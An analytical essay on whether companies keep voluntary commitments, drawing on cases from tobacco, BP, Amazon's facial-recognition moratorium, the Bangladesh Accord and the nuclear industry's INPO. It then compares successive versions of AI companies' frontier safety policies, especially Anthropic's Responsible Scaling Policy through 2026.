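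The suspension of political donations in 2021 is easier to follow, because American law requires companies' political action committees to disclose what they give. On 6 January rioters stormed the Capitol, and 147 Republican members of Congress voted against accepting the results of the presidential election. Many large companies then announced that they would suspend donations, either to the 147 objectors or to everyone. Both kinds of suspension required little sacrifice at first, because politicians need less money just after an election.

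Zhao Li and Richard DiSalvo compared large companies that pledged to withhold money from the objectors with others that did not. Companies whose stakeholders leaned towards the Democrats were more likely to pledge. The comparison can't show that stakeholders forced the decision, because these companies may also have had less to gain from the objectors. But it suggests that whom a company pledged to satisfy may help predict whether the pledge will last, since a company that pledged to satisfy its staff will still have most of that staff a year later.

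Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, counted more than $18 million that about 700 companies and industry groups gave during the first year to objectors and to party committees that supported them. Many of these donors had never made a pledge, so the total doesn't measure broken promises. Companies that had made one could also get around it by giving to a party committee that supported objectors instead of to the objectors themselves.

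Companies responded differently. JPMorgan Chase suspended all its political action committee's donations in January 2021 and resumed some that summer, but said it would withhold money until after the 2022 elections from members of Congress who had objected to certifying the 2020 presidential election. Microsoft set a similar period. Toyota kept giving to objectors, stopped in July 2021 after heavy criticism, and resumed less than a year later, in 2022, as the midterm elections approached and Republicans looked likely to win the House.

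The end dates that JPMorgan and Microsoft announced made their promises easy to check, but objectors also knew how long they would have to wait. A company that resumes on the announced date has kept its word, so counting it with the companies that resumed early would be a mistake. But keeping a promise with an end date is weak evidence of what the company would do without one.

### Promising what was already under way

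Companies can keep all their promises and still change very little. In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England. Food and drinks companies and other employers signed voluntary pledges to improve people's health, with no penalty for falling short.

In 2015, Cécile Knai and colleagues tried to estimate how much new action the food pledges had prompted. They read the plans and progress reports that companies had submitted and judged whether each action had started before the company signed. They concluded that 37% of the actions were clearly under way already and another 37% possibly were, which leaves only about a quarter that looked new.

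The evaluators based these judgements on reports that were often thin, and they had no similar companies outside the scheme for comparison. Some of the 74% may also owe something to the pledges, because actions that had already started might have stalled without them. The evaluators were also concerned that the pledges left out some of the measures most likely to improve diets, such as changing prices and restricting marketing.

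The alcohol pledges show how hard it is to tell whether a pledge caused a change, even when the target is a number. Drinks companies promised to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by the end of 2015, largely by selling weaker products. (A British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol.) An official interim assessment reported that they had passed the target early, with 1.3 billion units removed. John Holmes, Colin Angus and Petra Meier objected in the *BMJ* that the assessment could not separate the effect of the pledge from changes in what people were buying anyway. If drinkers were already switching to weaker beer, the companies could meet the target by supplying what those drinkers wanted.

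A pledge can also do harm if it replaces something stronger. Before 2011 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, set salt targets for food companies and closely monitored their progress. The voluntary Responsibility Deal then replaced this system. Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the annual fall in men's average daily salt intake slowed from 0.20 grams between 2003 and 2010 to 0.11 grams between 2011 and 2014. For women it slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. They attributed the slowdown to the Responsibility Deal, but they had no comparison group because the whole country changed systems at once, and companies may have made the easiest cuts first. The possibility still matters for AI, where companies often offer voluntary commitments while legislators are deciding whether to pass a law. It may be more appropriate to compare such a commitment with the law it displaced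 than with having no rules.

### Which features explain persistence

Researchers who study these programmes tend to recommend similar remedies. In the Tuck School article, King says that effective programmes have an outside force to discipline members, an impartial check on compliance, and a way to revise their rules. His advice fits the evidence, but much of that evidence comes from weak programmes that achieved little. Responsible Care had neither outside audits nor penalties in the years the pollution studies covered, and Climate Challenge had no penalties, so their failure doesn't show which missing feature would have made them effective.

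The American nuclear industry offers the best contrast on sanctions. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and either difference could have made cooperation easier. Because this is only one success, in an industry that differed in several ways, nobody can say how much of the success the sanctions explain.

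The evidence on scrutiny is more mixed than King's advice implies. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer targets disappeared in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions attracted more media coverage, but more disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure. Companies in those countries may have faced more pressure to succeed and found it easier to drop a target than to miss it publicly, or companies elsewhere may have claimed successes that nobody verified. Either way, an auditor who examines only a company's current list of commitments will miss the ones it has deleted.

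Early joining predicts better behaviour but probably doesn't cause it. Forcing the late utilities to sign in March 1995 would not have given them the early joiners' investments or regulators. Early joining would also become a less useful sign once companies learned that observers rewarded it, because a tactical company can join early as easily as late when the pledge has no penalty. The utilities' behaviour seems to have depended on what they had spent before anybody asked them to sign.

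It is clearest why a continuing threat would work, since it changes what a company gains by keeping its word. The drug companies with the most to lose from regulation restrained themselves most, and Toyota's donations changed with the criticism it received. But when a threat fades, other conditions usually change too. Insurers gained power over drug prices as health reform failed, and the objectors became more useful to donors as time passed after the riot and an election approached.

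Introducing one feature at a time would provide better evidence. Suppose twenty AI companies signed the same testing pledge and a regulator drew lots to assign outside auditors to ten of them in the first year and the other ten in the second. Both groups would face the same politics and market, so any difference between them in the first year would probably come from the audits. A trial with twenty companies could detect only a large effect, and rivals might copy one another, but it would still separate the effect of audits from differences between companies that volunteer for them and those that don't.

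## Case histories of pledges dropped and pledges kept

Large samples can show how often companies keep a certain kind of promise, but they rarely show why a particular company kept or dropped one. Learning why requires following a single promise from the pressure that produced it to the point where keeping it became inconvenient. Five promises made between 1954 and 2020 are documented well enough to do this. For each, the useful facts are what the pressure was, what the promise required the company to give up, who could undo it, who checked it, and what happened when conditions changed.

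### The Frank Statement

Late in 1953, the American press reported that researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke. Tobacco shares fell. On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations replied with a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the text, they ran it in more than 400 newspapers and aimed to reach 43 million Americans.

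The tobacco companies accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to always cooperate with those who protect public health. They also pledged to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes.

Only the research pledge was specific enough to check, and in a narrow sense the companies kept it. The committee and its successor spent roughly $300 million on research over four decades, a small fraction of what the companies spent on advertising. But the companies controlled the budget, and their lawyers eventually chose some of the projects. The companies also did not specify in the advertisement what finding would convince them that smoking was dangerous, or what they would do then. That March, a Philip Morris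 vice-president went further and said the company would stop business the next day if it knew its product harmed customers. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that Philip Morris would decide for itself what counted as knowing.

Ten years later the evidence was much stronger. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* calls the findings blunt and unequivocal. The companies still treated the question as open. A later document in the center's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) describes executives considering paid advertisements, one of which, drafted in 1964, would have listed 25 major questions that scientists had not yet answered. Since some questions always remain unanswered, the promise to support research had become a reason not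 to act on its findings.

Lawsuits forced the companies to release internal papers, mostly in the 1990s, and only then did outsiders learn what the companies had privately believed. In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A Tobacco Institute official wrote in 1972 that the industry's strategy had been to create doubt about the health charge without denying it. In 2006, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and she traced the scheme back to the meetings that led to the Frank Statement.

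These papers don't prove that every signatory was lying in January 1954. The chemist worked for one company, the evidence was newer then, and some executives may have hoped that research would clear their product. That defence is hard to maintain for the late 1950s and impossible after 1964. An observer in 1954 could not have read the papers, but could have asked the companies what evidence would make them change or withdraw the product. The companies named none, and that was a warning sign visible to any newspaper reader.

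### BP's output target

In February 2020, after years of pressure on oil companies from climate campaigners and some large investors, BP announced that it aimed to reach net zero emissions by 2050. That August, in *From International Oil Company to Integrated Energy Company* (2020), it promised to increase low-carbon investment tenfold by 2030. More surprisingly for an oil company, it also planned to produce 40% less oil and gas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP Announces It Will Cut Oil and Gas Production 40 Percent* (2020) called this a breakthrough.

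BP weakened the target in February 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. The first column below uses figures from S&P Global (2020), which count gas as the equivalent amount of oil.

| | August 2020 | February 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned output in 2030, barrels a day | About 1.5 million | About 2 million | 2.3 to 2.5 million |
| Change from 2.6 million in 2019 | About 40% lower | About 25% lower | 4% to 12% lower |
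| BP's latest results | Record quarterly loss | Record annual profit | Annual profit down by about a third |
| Average price of Brent crude oil | $42 in 2020 | $101 in 2022 | $81 in 2024 |

BP argues that the world changed. In 2023 its chief executive, Bernard Looney, said that people needed secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Europe had run short of gas. In 2025 his successor, Murray Auchincloss, said that BP had moved too far and too fast because it expected a rapid shift away from oil and gas.

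The energy crisis of 2022 is a plausible reason for BP's first revision, since hardly anyone foresaw it in August 2020 and other oil companies also scaled back their climate plans. But it does not explain the second revision, because BP moved further from its target after prices had fallen. Auchincloss's explanation fits 2025 better, as does pressure from shareholders unhappy with the share price. The hedge fund Elliott, which wanted BP to concentrate on oil and gas, held about 5% of the company by the time of the announcement. Elliott can't have started the retreat, though, because Reuters reported in October 2024, before the stake became public, that BP had dropped the target.

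The timing of the original promise matters as much. BusinessGreen reported that BP announced the cut alongside a record quarterly loss. Oil was cheap, and BP had just lowered its own forecast of future prices, so giving up output looked inexpensive. The first revision restored about 500,000 barrels a day. Leaving that oil in the ground would cost BP $365 million a year if its profit were $2 a barrel, and $3.65 billion if its profit were $20.

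The wording was also looser than the headline. KeyFacts Energy reports the target as a 40% decline "through active portfolio management", which includes selling oilfields to other companies. A buyer would usually keep pumping, so BP could have met part of the target without reducing the world's output. Oil Change International (2020) pointed out that the target excluded BP's share of production by Rosneft, a Russian oil giant. BP also named no price, shortage or other event that would make it reconsider. If it had said in 2020 that it would cut output only while oil stayed below $60, the pledge would have allowed the 2023 revision, and the campaigners would have known from the start how limited it was.

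The evidence suggests that the target was a business forecast that BP presented as a commitment. The executives may well have believed in it. A congressional committee obtained two internal BP documents that are consistent with that. Slides present a cut of "over 40%", and a script repeats the public plans for low-carbon spending. This is slight evidence, because a company preparing its staff to explain a strategy would repeat the public version whether or not it meant to keep to it.

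BP publishes its output every quarter, so anyone could check it, and BP announced both revisions openly, unlike the companies that dropped their emissions targets without saying so. But the board could change the target without anyone's permission. Shareholders had supported BP's climate plan with 88% of their votes in 2022, and BP gave them no separate vote on either revision. In April 2025 about a quarter of votes went against the chairman, Helge Lund, who had already said he would leave. The same 2020 announcement had included a quarterly dividend of 5.25 cents a share, which BP then raised several times while it was weakening the output target. Investors could sell their shares if they didn't get the dividend they wanted, but campaigners who wanted less oil had no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

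### Amazon's moratorium

On 10 June 2020, Amazon began a one-year pause on selling facial recognition to the police. Its product, Rekognition, can compare a photograph of a suspect with a large set of others. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) had campaigned against these sales for two years, partly because research had found such systems less accurate on people with darker skin. The pause came two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis and, as Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020) noted, two days after IBM left the general facial recognition business. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, reported that Amazon did not explain the timing.

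Amazon appears not to have planned in advance to stop selling to the police in June 2020. In a 2022 document for shareholders, it said it had spent significant resources in early 2020 on new legal terms for police customers, which, among other things, required them to disclose their use of the product. Amazon would have had little reason to negotiate those terms if it had expected to stop selling to the police a few months later.

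Amazon gave up little with the pause. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Courthouse News that she had found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, and one had already decided against it. Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, quoted harsher critics who dismissed the announcement as a "public relations stunt".

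Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, although a company making only a tactical concession could have resumed sales in June 2021 and blamed Congress. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reported that a spokesperson gave no further detail. The ACLU (2021) argued that the dangers were the same as a year before. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2021) asked what "until further notice" meant, since Amazon could resume sales whenever it liked.

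Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software has outlasted its original term by years, although no law or contract required that. Before treating this as proof of sincerity, an observer should compare what Amazon lost by keeping the ban with what it would have lost by lifting it. Amazon was giving up few police customers, and announcing a return to the business would have revived the bad publicity, so even a reluctant company had enough reason to keep the ban. The moratorium may therefore be fragile, because a large police contract or a friendlier public would give Amazon more reason to lift it.

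The scope of the promise is less stable than its duration. The 2020 statement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", with exceptions for groups that look for missing children and victims of trafficking. IAPP's *Rep. seeks details on Amazon's facial recognition ban* records that Jimmy Gomez, a member of Congress, immediately complained that it was ambiguous. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition. In a reply published by FedScoop, Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and described it as a ban on police departments using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. That description does not cover other features or purposes, and perhaps not other agencies. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating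 it, which leaves unclear whether the FBI has to follow it.

A former Amazon employee has also alleged in a British lawsuit that British police use the company's technology on millions of mugshots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* had not verified his documents, and Amazon denies a breach. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* described the company's growing business in police surveillance and reported claims that Justice Department contracts had sidestepped the moratorium.

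Nobody outside Amazon audits its moratorium. The company set out the restriction in the service terms of its cloud division, AWS, and can rewrite those terms when it chooses. One version is dated 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). An observer who wants to know whether the promise still stands would need to compare successive versions of the terms and find out who is using the product. The second task is much harder, and the users can change while the wording of the moratorium stays the same.

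### Two safety agreements in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and campaigners had spent about two years asking Western clothing brands to sign a binding agreement on factory safety. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap helped write the text, then announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring. The agreement needed four brands to sign before it took effect, and only two had done so.

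Within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, unions had persuaded clothing brands to sign a safety agreement. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports that the first signatories included 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and that 220 brands had signed by July 2015. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a five-year programme in which independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year towards the programme, depending on how much it bought.

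Unlike most corporate promises, the Accord could be enforced against a brand that broke it. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, would hear the complaint. Either side could appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration, then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the arbitrator's ruling.

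Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies refused to accept that much legal risk. In July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which was also due to last five years. It inspected factories, published results and arranged loans for repairs. But unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration.

The Alliance, the weaker agreement, did at least as well as the Accord if judged only by repairs. The Accord's engineers had inspected more than 1,100 factories by late 2014 and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. By the time the first Accord ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the problems found in the initial inspections. The Alliance reported in December 2018 that its active factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

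The two percentages aren't fully comparable. The Alliance's figure leaves out more than 170 factories that it had cut ties with. Some factories supplied members of both groups, so the Accord's inspectors and customers were partly responsible for the Alliance's results. The Alliance's members also knew that journalists would compare them with the Accord. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that only an enforceable contract could have got the factories repaired.

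Arbitration made a difference where brands fell behind. In 2016 the two global unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to help pay for the work. The tribunal ruled in 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. The brands stayed anonymous, and because they settled, the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the agreement. But the unions had used arbitration to get a brand to pay for repairs, which they could not have done under the Alliance.

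The contrast was clearest when the five years ended. The Alliance closed, and some of its members started a smaller monitoring organisation. About 190 brands signed a new agreement, the 2018 Transition Accord, although the first contract didn't oblige them to. The unions could still demand it and name any company that left.

Then a garment supplier that had not signed the Accord sued it, and Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close. After long negotiations, the office handed its inspections in 2020 to a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners hold a third of the seats. Some labour groups feared that the owners would soften the inspections. The brands remained bound under a separate agreement, the International Accord, which they signed in 2021 and renewed in 2023. It kept binding arbitration and later expanded to Pakistan.

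The Accord lasted because its parties kept renewing it, but any brand could leave each time it expired. A contract with an AI company would have the same weakness unless someone with a stake in renewing it was a party from the start.

### Inspectors from rival power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and by December the power companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed safety at American nuclear plants, cites Joseph Rees's finding that the industry also wanted to avoid stricter regulation. INPO was partly a tactical concession, but it has lasted for more than 45 years.

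In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island as a form of communal self-regulation. The companies were hostages because another meltdown anywhere could have ruined them all, so each had a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. This differs from commitment theory, where a hostage is something a party hands over to back its promise.

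The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other power companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, then gave it a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president read out every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

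Plant owners insure against damage on their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges less for plants with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. As of 2011, none had tried. NEIL's staff could then read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. By January 2025, according to INPO's chapter in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, members had authorised INPO to give NEIL copies of its evaluation reports.

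INPO still needed government backing. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where staff were sometimes asleep on duty. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure worked slowly until the NRC used its legal power, and then helped remove managers whom the NRC might have found hard to remove itself.

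The oil spill commission gave an example of what can happen without that support. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

For outsiders, INPO's main weakness is its secrecy. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because their words stay private. It spent nine years fighting a lawsuit from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader over its reports, and won in 1993. Rees could study those reports only because one member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is federally owned and subject to freedom of information law. In 1985 a review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants. StoneTurn reports that the industry rejected only this recommendation. The public therefore has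 to trust a body whose board consists mostly of executives whose plants it inspects. The main safeguards are that NRC staff can read the reports at each plant and that INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules.

INPO has not prevented every serious lapse either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this by following their own procedures. Managers had put production first despite more than twenty years of inspections by fellow professionals.

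Since 1979, some states have opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave companies reasons to cut costs and to keep information from one another. Yet every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has remained a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2025 they paid most of INPO's annual budget of about $110 million and lent it an estimated 650 staff for short assignments.

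Since 2021, INPO has also loosened its approach for good performers by replacing some full inspections with shorter visits by a basic team of about four people, although international peer reviews with 18 to 25 experts continue. INPO presents this as a way to concentrate on the riskiest plants. Sudden reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. Nothing links that increase to the smaller teams, and it may have been chance. But an outsider who cannot read the reports would struggle to tell whether the shorter visits are a sensible saving or the start of a decline.

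### Why the famous cases mislead

Case histories are useful for showing how promises fail or last. The tobacco papers show that a company can fund real research for decades to delay its conclusions. Surveys would probably have recorded the promise to fund research as kept. In the Bangladesh cases, unions used a contract against a brand, which is better evidence that such contracts work than any theoretical argument.

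Case histories can't show how often companies keep their promises, because people write about the cases with memorable endings. Suppose that 100 companies make safety promises, of which 60 keep them and 40 break them. If historians write about half of the broken promises and one in 20 of the kept ones, readers will find 20 accounts of broken promises and three of kept ones. They would conclude that companies break 87% of their promises, when the real figure is 40%. The choice of cases can also make self-regulation look more successful than it is. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is famous because it succeeded, and people looking for models of self-regulation study it far more than the trade bodies that accomplished nothing.

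Most broken promises probably end too quietly for historians to notice. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for instance, the oil industry promised substantial funds for research into cleaning up spills. The oil spill commission gave that promise one sentence, which said that the industry soon forgot it. The commission came across the promise only because another company had a larger spill 21 years later.

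The available company records are just as uneven. Historians can read the tobacco companies' letters because states and smokers sued the companies, and some of BP's because Congress demanded them. They have no comparable papers from Amazon about June 2020, or from most of the brands that joined the Accord, but this gap is not evidence that those companies had purer motives. Executives who expect lawsuits write less down, so historians may one day learn less about an AI company's intentions from its files than they did from the tobacco companies' files.

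## AI companies' safety policies, compared version by version

Outsiders can compare each version of an AI company's published safety policies with the one before, though they can't read its internal files as historians read the tobacco companies'. The work is slow because a revision may change only a few words in twenty pages. It shows only what the company promises, which may differ from what its staff do. But it can reveal a weakened commitment before the company has had occasion to break it.

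### What the documents promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether a named executive is responsible for risk and whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%.

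The criteria are demanding, but companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use. A framework that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%. The gap between such a framework and the median company was widest in governance, where the framework would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could copy many of these governance practices, such as internal audits and risk committees, from banks.

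A high score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. G42, an Emirati company, scored 38% on governance, while Google DeepMind scored 12%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Most of the frameworks also described pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and usually left the final decision to executives. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Counting broken promises would therefore make the companies with the vaguest commitments look the most reliable.

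In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator they found published evidence it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

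A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company had disclosed about itself by 31 December 2024. A careful company might say little about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The five companies that scored above zero on weight security averaged about 54%, close to the overall average for all commitments. The low figure for weight security therefore reflects how many companies were silent more than how well they protect their models.

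Earlier signatories tended to score higher, just as early joiners did better in the Climate Challenge programme. But the earlier signatories included most of the largest AI developers, which publish more about their models anyway. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it was already doing.

### A few words at a time

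xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. Stelling and colleagues compared the versions and found several places where the wording had become weaker.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, telling law enforcement about a threat | It would do so "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, revising its written case that a model is safe | The case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
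| Google DeepMind, when AI speeds up AI research dangerously | Progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The xAI versions date from February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind's from February and September 2025. xAI's earlier wording committed it to calling the police, but the later wording let it choose whether to call. Outsiders could measure the doubling that Google DeepMind had earlier given as an example, and could use its list of councils to see whose decision to ask about.

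Each change could have an innocent explanation. Google DeepMind may have found that nobody could measure the pace of research well enough to say when it had doubled, or it may have expected to reach that pace soon, and the new text would be the same either way. Stelling and colleagues conclude that, without a change log and published reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. They add that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public document. California now requires large developers to explain material changes, which should make adaptation and weakening easier to tell apart.

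Two companies are too few to show how often revisions weaken a policy. The comparison also focused on changes that lowered a company's score, although the same Google DeepMind revision added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Anyone who collects only the weakened passages will conclude that every revision weakens the policy.

A dropped commitment is harder to notice than a changed verb, because someone who reads only the later version has no reason to look for it. OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, because its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found this commitment missing from the later version they graded.

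### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest record of changes to its safety policy. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers every version since September 2023, and the company also publishes a marked-up copy for most revisions. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Version | In force from | What became looser | What became stricter |
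|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three, and no fixed safety margin | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
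| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular public reports on the risks of all its released models |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Nothing | An oversight trust can demand outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated research, and fewer staff guaranteed the full risk reports | A duty to disclose when it has removed material from a public report |

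Even a good change log may not show whether a change makes a policy stricter or looser. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare the two versions to find out whether models will now reach the threshold sooner or later.

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. The new version relaxed both requirements. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. These explanations are reasonable, and the company volunteered lapses that outsiders would probably never have found,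 but it still lowered the requirements after failing to meet them.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most important promise in Anthropic's original policy, which was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The version that SaferAI graded allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act.

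Version 3.0 removed the general promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are among the recommendations. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

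Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both requiring a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, and it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies when a competitor that hasn't contained the risk is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under most pressure to continue.

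The July 2026 revision made these promises less likely to take effect. Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI tools as crossing the threshold if they only keep AI progress at its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The same threshold determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so narrowing it can postpone that duty too.

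### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes in version 3.0. It had found thresholds much harder to judge than it expected, especially in biology, where its models now passed most of the quick tests. Governments had also become less interested in safety regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

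The first two reasons rest partly on things Anthropic learned after 2023. The third does not, because Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them to. If the pause depended on that hope, Anthropic could have said so in the original policy.

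Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. He has a financial interest in the company through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he defends the change by arguing that the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have needed protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. He argues that staff who wrote risk assessments would therefore have been under constant pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

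Anthropic's record is consistent with this argument. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model had crossed a lower threshold, so it adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of junior AI researchers. It judged that its newest model had not crossed that threshold, but published the kind of risk report that crossing it would have required. Both precautions were manageable for the company, and nobody knows whether it would have been as cautious if the same doubt had meant stopping for two years.

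Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly worked. He credits it with making many departments cooperate on filters that stop people from using Anthropic's models to help make weapons, and concludes that a company responds best to ambitious but achievable goals. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but he doesn't think every change should be hard.

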